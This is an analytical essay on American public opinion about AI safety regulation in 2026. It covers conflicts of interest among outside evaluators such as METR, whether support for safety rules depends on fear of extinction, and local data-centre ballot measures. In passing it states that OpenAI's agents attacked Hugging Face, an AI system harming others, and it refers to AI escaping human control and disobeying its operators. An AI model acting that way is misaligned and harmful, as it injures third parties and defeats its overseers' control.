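Distrust also did not affect what people bought. Three days later, in a survey disguised as unrelated, Burnitt and colleagues offered participants an $8 gift card that they could spend only on orange juice. The Trump group valued it at $1.69 and the Biden group at $1.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

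It would be hard to stop people from associating an agency's rule with the president. When television news mentioned an agency's regulation, it also mentioned a presidential administration within the same 15 seconds in 37% of cases. For formally independent agencies, the figure was still 34%.

### The dispute over outside evaluators

Private evaluators do not answer to a president, but critics think they are too close to the companies. The argument is mostly about METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

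*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes the fullest case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to step aside, and that METR's staff might have to do so under the same standard.

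Another complaint is about METR's financial ties to AI companies. METR does not take cash from them, but it accepts free use of their models, which is the main thing they sell. SE Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR back through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this proves that anyone has influenced METR's findings, and SE Gyges praises its professionalism, but a suspicious voter would not need proof to distrust it.

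Critics have found personal ties to OpenAI as well. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

METR replies that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Defenders of the evaluators add that AI research has always been a small field, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to judging its models. The point about competence is fair, but defenders who make it are conceding that evaluators have the ties critics object to.

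Evaluators have tried to write common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter asking companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) answered that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with the industry. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

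The forum also has a detailed standard for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps in it. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh. To illustrate, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group with their father's money. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

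METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than who its staff are married to. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's request for the industry to slow down. The finding was embarrassing, but investors may have welcomed it, so it is not clear that publishing it went against Anthropic's interests.

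A disagreement published the same day is more convincing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic did not think they had reached. An evaluator captured by Anthropic would have had little reason to bring this up.

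However, readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and did. The public therefore has to take METR's word for its conclusions, so METR's reputation matters much more than it would if METR could publish everything.

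There is no agreement on how to pay for evaluation. METR works without pay, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should get fair compensation, as they do in more established industries. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients and would survive losing Anthropic, but a voter who hears only that Anthropic pays its own inspector probably won't consider that.

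Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. This would solve the problem of friendly inspectors, because rivals have no reason to be lenient, but they would have strong reasons to exaggerate the problems they find and copy what they like. One White House official told Curi that "these people are not 12-year-olds," and the White House mostly wants the companies to sort the matter out themselves.

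### Whether independent enforcement would be enough

Independent enforcement might win over people who think a safety rule is a sham, but not those who resent Amodei's gain, and its likely effect on support is small. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, putting the government in charge of writing a rule added three points to support, though people may care more about who enforces it. On the earlier estimate from climate research, news of executives' profits might cut support for a required safety review from 65% to between 50% and 58%. If independent enforcement also added three points, support would recover to between 53% and 61%. For the CBS News question about making companies slow down or stop, support might fall from 55% to between 40% and 47%, and the three points would bring it back to between 43% and 50%. So a testing law could probably keep majority support despite news that it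 enriches Anthropic, and independent enforcement would slightly widen the margin, but a slowdown would need more than independent enforcement to keep its majority.

Congress could meet most of the critics' objections fairly cheaply. It could make every frontier AI company pay into a common fund, let a bipartisan commission assign the evaluators, and bar those evaluators from working for the companies for a few years afterwards. Even at the $400,000 a year that Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, 100 evaluators would cost $40 million a year in salaries, or about 0.002% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Giving evaluators the power to punish companies would be harder. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it cannot fine the company or stop it from training a model.

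Most voters will never read about the commission or the fund. They are more likely to notice if an inspector blocks a model that Anthropic wants to release and the company's shares fall. That would do more than any assurance about the inspector's independence to convince them that the rule was not written for Anthropic's benefit.

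## Whether support for safety rules depends on fear of human extinction

An inspector who blocks a new model will impress only voters who think the model could have done harm. Much of Amodei's case for a slower pace is about AI escaping human control, which some voters regard as science fiction. If only people who fear extinction want safety rules, support could disappear when the fear fades or when critics persuade people that the companies invented it. Support is more secure if people who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity also want the rules, and a rule that happens to make Amodei richer is then more likely to survive.

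### How many unconcerned people want safety standards

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this.

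Quinnipiac does not seem to have published support for the standards broken down by concern, but 86% of adults supported them and only 73% said they were concerned. So at least 13% of adults must have supported the standards without saying they were concerned, which is at least 48% of the remaining 27%.

The true share is probably well above 48%, because that limit assumes every concerned person supported the standards. If 70% of the unconcerned supported them, for example, then 92% of the concerned did. Opposition was also so low that supporters must outnumber opponents among the 25% who said they were not concerned. In the worst case, that 25% consisted of 11 points in favour, 9 against and 5 with no opinion.

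The same arithmetic works for the poll's other questions, though it shows much less about a slowdown.

| What people wanted | All adults | Lowest possible share among the 27% who did not say they were concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI, as very or somewhat important | 91% | 67% |
| Independent safety standards | 86% | 48% |
| Companies to slow down or stop | 77% | 15% |
| Companies to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety | 30% | 0% |

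So unconcerned people may or may not want a slowdown, but a large share of them certainly want standards.

### What it means to be concerned

People can be concerned about extinction without expecting it, just as they buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveyed 2,444 Americans about AI in April 2023, pointed out that people asked how concerned they are might answer based on how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

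Far fewer people say that extinction is likely. The figure was 27% in a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. If only those people count as believers, the other 73% are doubters, and at least 59 of the 86 percentage points of support for independent standards came from doubters. That means at least 81% of doubters would support the standards.

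This calculation combines two polls with different samples, taken four months apart. More people may have come to expect extinction over the summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But even if the share of believers had risen to 40% by late September, at least 77% of doubters would still have supported the standards.

People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom rank it among their most important issues. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Another 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up over nine in ten of those who thought it likely. It therefore seems unlikely that fear of extinction is the main source of support for safety rules.

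Concern has risen since 2023, but beliefs about the likelihood of extinction are harder to track. In a YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities set out to replicate, 18% were very concerned that AI might end the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. Quinnipiac's total was 73%, and its "very concerned" share was more than double YouGov's. The true rise is probably smaller than 27 points, because Quinnipiac asked about AI threatening human survival, which is a weaker outcome than ending the human race.

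Yet 44% of people in that YouGov poll called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, well above Jain's 27% three years later. Concern rose over that period, so belief probably did not fall. Rethink Priorities got much lower figures in the same month as YouGov by adding a deadline. In its poll, 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Most people have apparently not settled on a probability, so a campaign should not count on a fixed group of people who think extinction is likely.

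### Other reasons to want the same rules

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Testing models before release could help with both, since testers can check whether a model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers and whether it disobeys its operators.

Others worry about work. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect the country's workforce as to want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone like Theusch could support a strict AI law without thinking about extinction.

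Some popular rules have nothing to do with extinction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey in which 76% thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Half of the respondents said they were worried about AI. Even if all of them wanted disclosure, about half of the other respondents did too, and no more than 12% of those others disagreed.

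In 2025, Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. If 27% of that sample had been unconcerned about extinction, at least 89% of that group would have wanted rules of some kind. But the question was so general that it left little room to disagree, and it didn't establish which rules people wanted. Someone who wanted only a label on fake videos could be among the 97%. A more specific question, about having independent experts test AI systems for safety before release, found 72% support.

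The AI Policy Institute also asked the likely voters it polled in June whether they were more excited about AI or more concerned about its risks, and 56% were more concerned. Since 78% of all respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, at least half of those who were excited, neutral or unsure must have preferred them too. Since 86% supported a guaranteed "off switch", at least 68% of that same group must have supported it.

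Young voters fit this pattern. Only 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over, but 74% of the younger group still wanted the off switch. This is a little surprising, because an off switch is mostly a defence against AI that escapes control. Less worried people may see it like the emergency stop on an escalator, as a precaution that doesn't inconvenience them and might be useful one day.

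However, the institute's question on standards described guardrails to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Reading it may have worried some voters who don't usually think about these risks. They might support a law less if a newspaper described it only as new paperwork for AI companies.

Support for safety rules extends beyond people who dislike AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same share as in the whole population. Just Capital's survey found strong support for a pause among daily users, and a 2026 Johns Hopkins survey found that both daily users and people who like AI wanted regulation. But these results don't show what people who dismiss the risk of extinction would accept, because someone can use and like a chatbot and still think that its successors might be dangerous.

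AI researchers are a better example of people with other priorities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% mentioned existential risk, while 11% mentioned malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Almost all of them agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people.

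The 3% understates how many researchers take extinction seriously, because each could name only one main worry, and another 4% mentioned keeping AI under control or in line with human values. The survey also took place two years before the attack on Hugging Face. But its results suggest that some of these researchers may oppose a slowdown that enriches the leading companies. About 4% were most worried about a few companies gaining too much power, and about 4% were most worried about inequality, each slightly more than the share most worried about extinction.

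### Whether stories about extinction change people's minds

Some critics of the AI companies think talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination. If they are right, Amodei's warnings could gain him some supporters and lose him others. A voter who wanted rules against biased hiring software might stop caring about it and then decide that extinction is too far-fetched to need a law.

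*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with three experiments on a total of 10,800 people. The participants were from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. They read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had committed to their analysis in advance.

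The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. People were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. So a campaign for safety rules can apparently mention extinction without losing people who care about discrimination or fake news, although emphasising present harms is better for most audiences.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts this result for individuals but notes that it doesn't settle what happens in institutions. A regulator with 50 staff that spends the year on extinction scenarios has less time to examine hiring software, whatever the public thinks. A company might prefer that focus, since a rule about a future danger may cost it less than a fine for something it did last month. A voter who suspected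 this motive could reject both the extinction warning and the safety rule.

The published results of these experiments cover what people worry about, not which laws they would support. No published experiment seems to have tested whether reading about extinction raises support for a particular rule. The closest evidence comes from a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

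Among people at a talk on extinction, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and nobody raised it. Because these people had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, the size of the change is a poor guide to how the general public would react.

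The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because there was little room for it to rise further. Independent safety standards already have 86% support, so more fear could add at most 14 points. It could add much more to support for a less popular measure, such as stopping development altogether.

News about a threat to jobs had only a modest average effect in Heinrich and Witko's experiment. Extinction is a bigger threat than unemployment but harder to imagine, so articles about it might not have a larger effect.

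### Rules that need the fear and rules that do not

People who think the idea of AI causing human extinction is absurd can still support testing, labelling and liability rules, because each has several justifications. Testing before release can catch a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Labels let viewers know that a video of a politician is fake, and liability rules let people sue if an AI agent empties their bank account.

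A long slowdown is harder to justify to people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction. It might give workers time to retrain and Congress time to pass laws, but it would also delay new medicines and better software. The benefit that could outweigh several years' delay is a lower risk of catastrophe, which doubters do not expect a slowdown to bring.

Rethink Priorities found some support for this distinction in its 2023 survey. People who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause on some AI research. They also tended to be more supportive of a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, but that link was too weak or unstable to rely on. People apparently favor an agency that approves products for many reasons, while support for a pause is tied more closely to how dangerous they think AI is.

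Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed another 2023 survey, of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk by combining four questions about whether AI was likely to cause extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. Among people alike in age, politics, trust and several other ways, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for banning its most advanced forms.

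Support for the strictest measures depended most on perceived risk, though the difference was small. Bullock and colleagues did not ask about testing or labels, where the link should be weakest. Three of their four questions about risk concerned harm in general, and people agreed with those more than with the one about extinction. Someone who expected AI to harm their grandchildren but not to kill everyone would still have scored high on perceived risk.

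In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety to innovation much more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. The two groups differed less over whether governments or technology firms should write the rules. Fear seems to affect what people want rules to achieve more than who they want to write them, so Amodei cannot expect frightened voters to be much more willing to let companies like his write the rules.

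People who see AI as an opportunity may pay particular attention to what a rule contains. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of European opinion, found that their support for legal requirements depended on how they assessed the policy itself rather than on ideology. This should help a well-designed testing law, but it could hurt a slowdown with a clause that favours the leading companies, because these people are the most likely to judge the slowdown by that clause.

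There is one awkward result for the idea that strict measures depend on fear of extinction. In the Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams covered, 68% of likely voters supported pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, which is about as strict as any proposal before Congress. If only 27% of voters think extinction is likely, at least 41% supported the bill without thinking so, which is more than half of all doubters in that sense. (If doubters are only the people who are unconcerned, it is possible that none of them supported it.)

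The likely explanation is that people have other reasons to support a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that the most popular reasons not to develop advanced AI concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Someone worried mainly about concentrated power might support Sanders's bill because it would restrain the companies, but would have a strong reason to oppose a slowdown that left Anthropic and OpenAI permanently ahead.

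### Why profits should matter more to doubters

Suppose a voter adds up what he likes about a rule, subtracts what he dislikes, and supports the rule if the total is above zero. He likes its benefits, including a lower risk of extinction if he believes in that risk. He dislikes the delay, the expense, and making AI executives richer. The scores in the table are invented.

| Voter and rule | Lower extinction risk | Other benefits | Delay and expense | Executives' gain | Total |
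|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer, testing | +10 | +10 | −3 | −4 | +13 |
| Doubter, testing | 0 | +10 | −3 | −4 | +3 |
| Believer, slowdown | +20 | +5 | −4 | −4 | +17 |
| Doubter, slowdown | 0 | +5 | −4 | −4 | −3 |

All four voters dislike the executives' gain equally, but this dislike changes only the doubter's decision. Without it, the doubter would give the slowdown a score of +1 and support it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula similarly implies that resentment matters most when people think they are getting nothing themselves.

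Doubters also have more reason to suspect the executives' motives. Believers can suppose that Amodei asked for a slowdown because he is frightened, but doubters who see nothing to fear need another explanation, and Sacks has suggested self-interest. News that a slowdown would raise Anthropic's share price would fit that explanation.

People who fear extinction do not necessarily trust AI executives, though. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. So at least 47% of adults must have been concerned about human survival and also distrusted the executives warning them about it, which is almost two thirds of everyone who was concerned. They might accept a slowdown that enriched Amodei, but they would probably want somebody else to run it.

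How much support a slowdown would lose depends on how many people doubt the risk of extinction. Suppose news about profits turned away half of the doubters who support a slowdown and a tenth of its other supporters. Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of slowing down or stopping. If doubters are the 27% who did not say they were concerned, and they contribute 16 of the 77 points, support would fall to 63%. If doubters are the 73% who do not call extinction likely, and they contribute 50 points, it would fall to 49%. Whether a slowdown keeps its majority could depend on whether people must expect extinction, or only worry about it, to accept the profits.

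No data seem to test this directly. Bullock and colleagues asked whether people trusted AI companies, including whether the creators of language models put safety over profits. Among people who saw the same amount of risk, those with less trust were slightly more supportive of slowing AI down. So people who suspected the companies of greed did not turn against a slowdown. But nothing in the survey suggested that the companies would profit from a slowdown, and in 2023 many people probably saw a slowdown as a punishment for them.

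An experiment could test this theory by asking people whether they fear that AI will cause human extinction, then randomly assigning them to read one of four texts. Two would describe a testing law and two a slowdown. One text in each pair would add that the law would make the founders of the leading AI companies billions of dollars richer. If the theory is right, the added sentence would reduce support most among people who doubt the extinction risk and read about the slowdown.

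The experiment would need a large sample. If 27% of 2,000 participants were unconcerned, only about 135 unconcerned people would read each text. The margin of error on the effect of the extra sentence would then be about 12 points, as large as the effect researchers would be looking for. With a sample as large as Lundgren and Tallberg's, it would be about 4.5 points. Researchers should also ask about extinction a few days before the experiment, because the question could make a slowdown look more attractive to somebody who had never thought about human survival.

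## What people do when AI reaches the ballot

Polls about AI laws measure hypothetical choices, but in 2026 some Americans voted in real contests involving AI. In June, Democrats in Manhattan chose a candidate for Congress after rival AI interests spent $27 million on the race. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. None of these votes was about a safety rule that enriches executives, but they help show whether people vote the way they answer polls.

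### The votes on data centres

Voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures that Bonatesta (2026) counted for the election website Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures in *Data Center Doldrums* and found the same single exception. Across those 47, the side that wanted restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. The table shows that side's average share for each type of measure.

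| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

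In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the city council's decision to rezone land for a developer, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

Surveys had predicted these results fairly well. In the National Security Institute's June survey, over three quarters of those with an opinion opposed a data centre in their area. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, an October poll found that 71% favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But the towns that voted were not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so these places already had organised opponents.

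Most of the ballots also offered a choice between a ban and no new restriction, leaving out the compromise that many people prefer. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey for an AI advocacy group, 58% of voters would allow a data centre that disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the grid equipment it needed and went through a public review, while 24% would stop it. The AI Policy Institute also found that offering guardrails reduced support for a local ban. The landslides therefore do not show that people would reject a data centre whatever the terms.

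### The town where the industry won

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 819 people where Applied Digital is building a large data centre. The measure would not have affected that project, but it would have required an independent review of the technical information, a public hearing and written findings backed by evidence for future large developments. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reported that residents voted 325 to 105 against it.

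The mayor opposed the measure, and the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against it. Michael Swartz, who belongs to the group that proposed it, complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the measure sound burdensome. He told the Minot Daily News, in *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), that he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. The mayor disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

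This small vote is relevant to AI because the measure would have required outside experts to check a project before officials approved it, much as an AI testing law would require them to check a model before release. National polls find large majorities for testing AI, but only 24% of Harwood's voters voted for the equivalent for industrial projects. The other four measures on procedure averaged 57%, still well short of the bans. Lundry's explanation is that people readily reject a data centre they can picture but divide closely over a procedure.

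Polls may therefore overstate how well a testing law would do after a campaign against it. The Maryland survey suggests otherwise, because most respondents still favoured tests after reading the arguments against them. But they also read arguments in favour and received no mailers. A single vote with 430 ballots is too little evidence to show which result is the better guide.

### Bills, water and company profits

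Most of the evidence suggests that voters in these landslides were motivated by concerns other than AI companies' profits, so the results give little support to the pessimistic view. In a TrueDot survey that Lundry describes, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centres, 15% named strain on the grid, 15% harm from AI and 13% water use. When the National Security Institute asked opponents to explain their views in their own words, the most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". Jamil Davis, an organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

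Even the worry about bills may partly reflect a broader dislike of having a data centre nearby. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that people who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data centre than people who expected higher ones. About half of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's other expectations. Whether people thought the data centre would make their community a better place to live mattered nearly three times as much as anything else.

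Researchers disagree about how much hostility to technology companies adds to opposition to data centres. Masley, a writer who reviewed the polls, doubts that people are blocking data centres to punish the companies, because only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, though 22% strongly disapprove of Meta. But someone can like Google's search engine and still resent the company's tax breaks. RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) reports the opposite conclusion, based on a survey of 6,872 voters that linked opposition to distrust of large technology companies and to doubts that people would share fairly in the gains from AI. That link does not show which opinion came first, because a person who hates the noise of a data centre may then start to distrust its owner.

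The clearest votes on company gains were about tax breaks. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters supported requiring the developer of a very large data centre to post a bond before getting certain tax incentives. Earlier in the year, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves the right to approve such incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state and local laws. Voters may have resented a gift to a rich company or wanted to protect their town from losing money, and the Perry result fits both motives.

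Offers to share the gains did not win many people over either. In October, Trump urged companies to pay a "dividend" to communities that accept data centres. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that in a poll of 2,500 voters that month, a majority said they would refuse a one-time cash payment of any size. Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000. When a developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000, some compared it to a bribe.

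Small costs, on the other hand, had a large effect. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a survey in which support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. This is discouraging for people who hope a modest dividend would make an AI policy popular, though an AI slowdown, unlike a data centre, would not bring noise to anyone's neighbourhood.

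### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, before running for Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports lighter regulation, made him its top target. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the fund spent $8 million opposing Bores, while groups that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him.

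On 23 June, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) put the gap at roughly four percentage points. Lasher had help from outside the AI industry, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

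Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the fund got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin may be right, but nobody can say how Bores would have done without the attacks. Bores also had $19 million of favourable spending and months of free publicity, and little-known candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn who they are.

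The race is equally weak evidence that the money worked. Rogelberg noted that Lasher was the expected winner, and Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's defeat. Lasher also supported AI regulation, so voters could not have rejected it by choosing him. About 35% of voters still chose Bores, which suggests that Anthropic's support does not ruin a candidate's chances, though it is unclear how many of those voters knew about Anthropic's role.

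Other races also leave it unclear whether voters were reacting against AI money. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a seat in the state Senate after criticising AI money and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the industry's political funds struggled to turn spending into victories in November. But Republicans did badly in general in that election, and the funds' spending may not have angered voters even where their candidates lost.

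The money may have more effect on politicians than on voters. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks the spending is partly a signal to lawmakers that they will become targets if they regulate AI without the industry's input. Bores gave the same warning during the campaign. If they are right, a fund could weaken a safety law even if it didn't change how anyone voted in an election.

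### How much AI matters when people vote

How much voters care about an issue is separate from how many of them agree about it. A voter may want AI companies to test their models and still vote for a candidate who opposes the tests, because that candidate promises cheaper groceries.

Estimates of how much voters care about AI vary widely. In NBC News' exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet in an October NBC poll reported in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% chose AI data centres as the single most important issue facing the country. A TrueDot survey in late October also found 3%, which ranked data centres 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for that survey and may have wanted a low figure, but NBC's October poll found the same share.

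TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of the difference. It asked a random half of its 1,952 voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% answered "a lot" or "some". Many people will evidently say an issue influenced their vote if the pollster assumes that it did.

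Even the lower figure of 33% is a lot of voters, but other issues mattered more. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. Worry about the cost of living may have made data centres matter more to voters, since Lundry and Reason both think voters saw them as a cause of high prices. AI as a whole also ranked low, coming 29th of 39 issues in research by the firm Blue Rose that Rogelberg cites, and last of 13 in the September poll for Bores's new group.

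Campaign results are also mixed. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. By then many Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out.

Suppose 80% of voters want a strict testing law and 20% do not, but only 3% choose a candidate because of it, and they split 80/20 as well. A member of Congress who opposes the law loses the votes of 2.4% of the electorate and gains those of 0.6%, a net loss of 1.8 points, which matters only in a close race. If one in ten of that 3% has heard of a clause in the law that favours Anthropic, the clause can affect only 0.3% of votes. Lawmakers then have little electoral reason to remove a clause that lobbyists have plenty of reason to ask for.

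### A law that nobody can see from the road

People object to a data centre more strongly the closer it is to them. Lundry cites a New Jersey poll in which voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. A national safety rule would not be located in anyone's town. Few people would notice its costs, and the shareholders' gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary stock market movements.

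Wilmington's residents could overturn their council's decision in a referendum, but the United States has no national referendum, so people who disliked a federal testing law would have to vote against the members of Congress who passed it. Most of them would be thinking about prices or corruption when they voted. Members of Congress could therefore probably pass a testing law that raised Anthropic's value without losing many votes at the next election. They could just as easily pass a weak law that the companies preferred, since few voters would check whether the tests were any good.

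That freedom would shrink if voters had something concrete to picture, such as a government cheque to an AI company. Secrecy might also make people angry. In the TrueDot survey, 28% of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. The group behind Harwood's measure formed because residents felt the city had approved Applied Digital's project before they had a chance to object.
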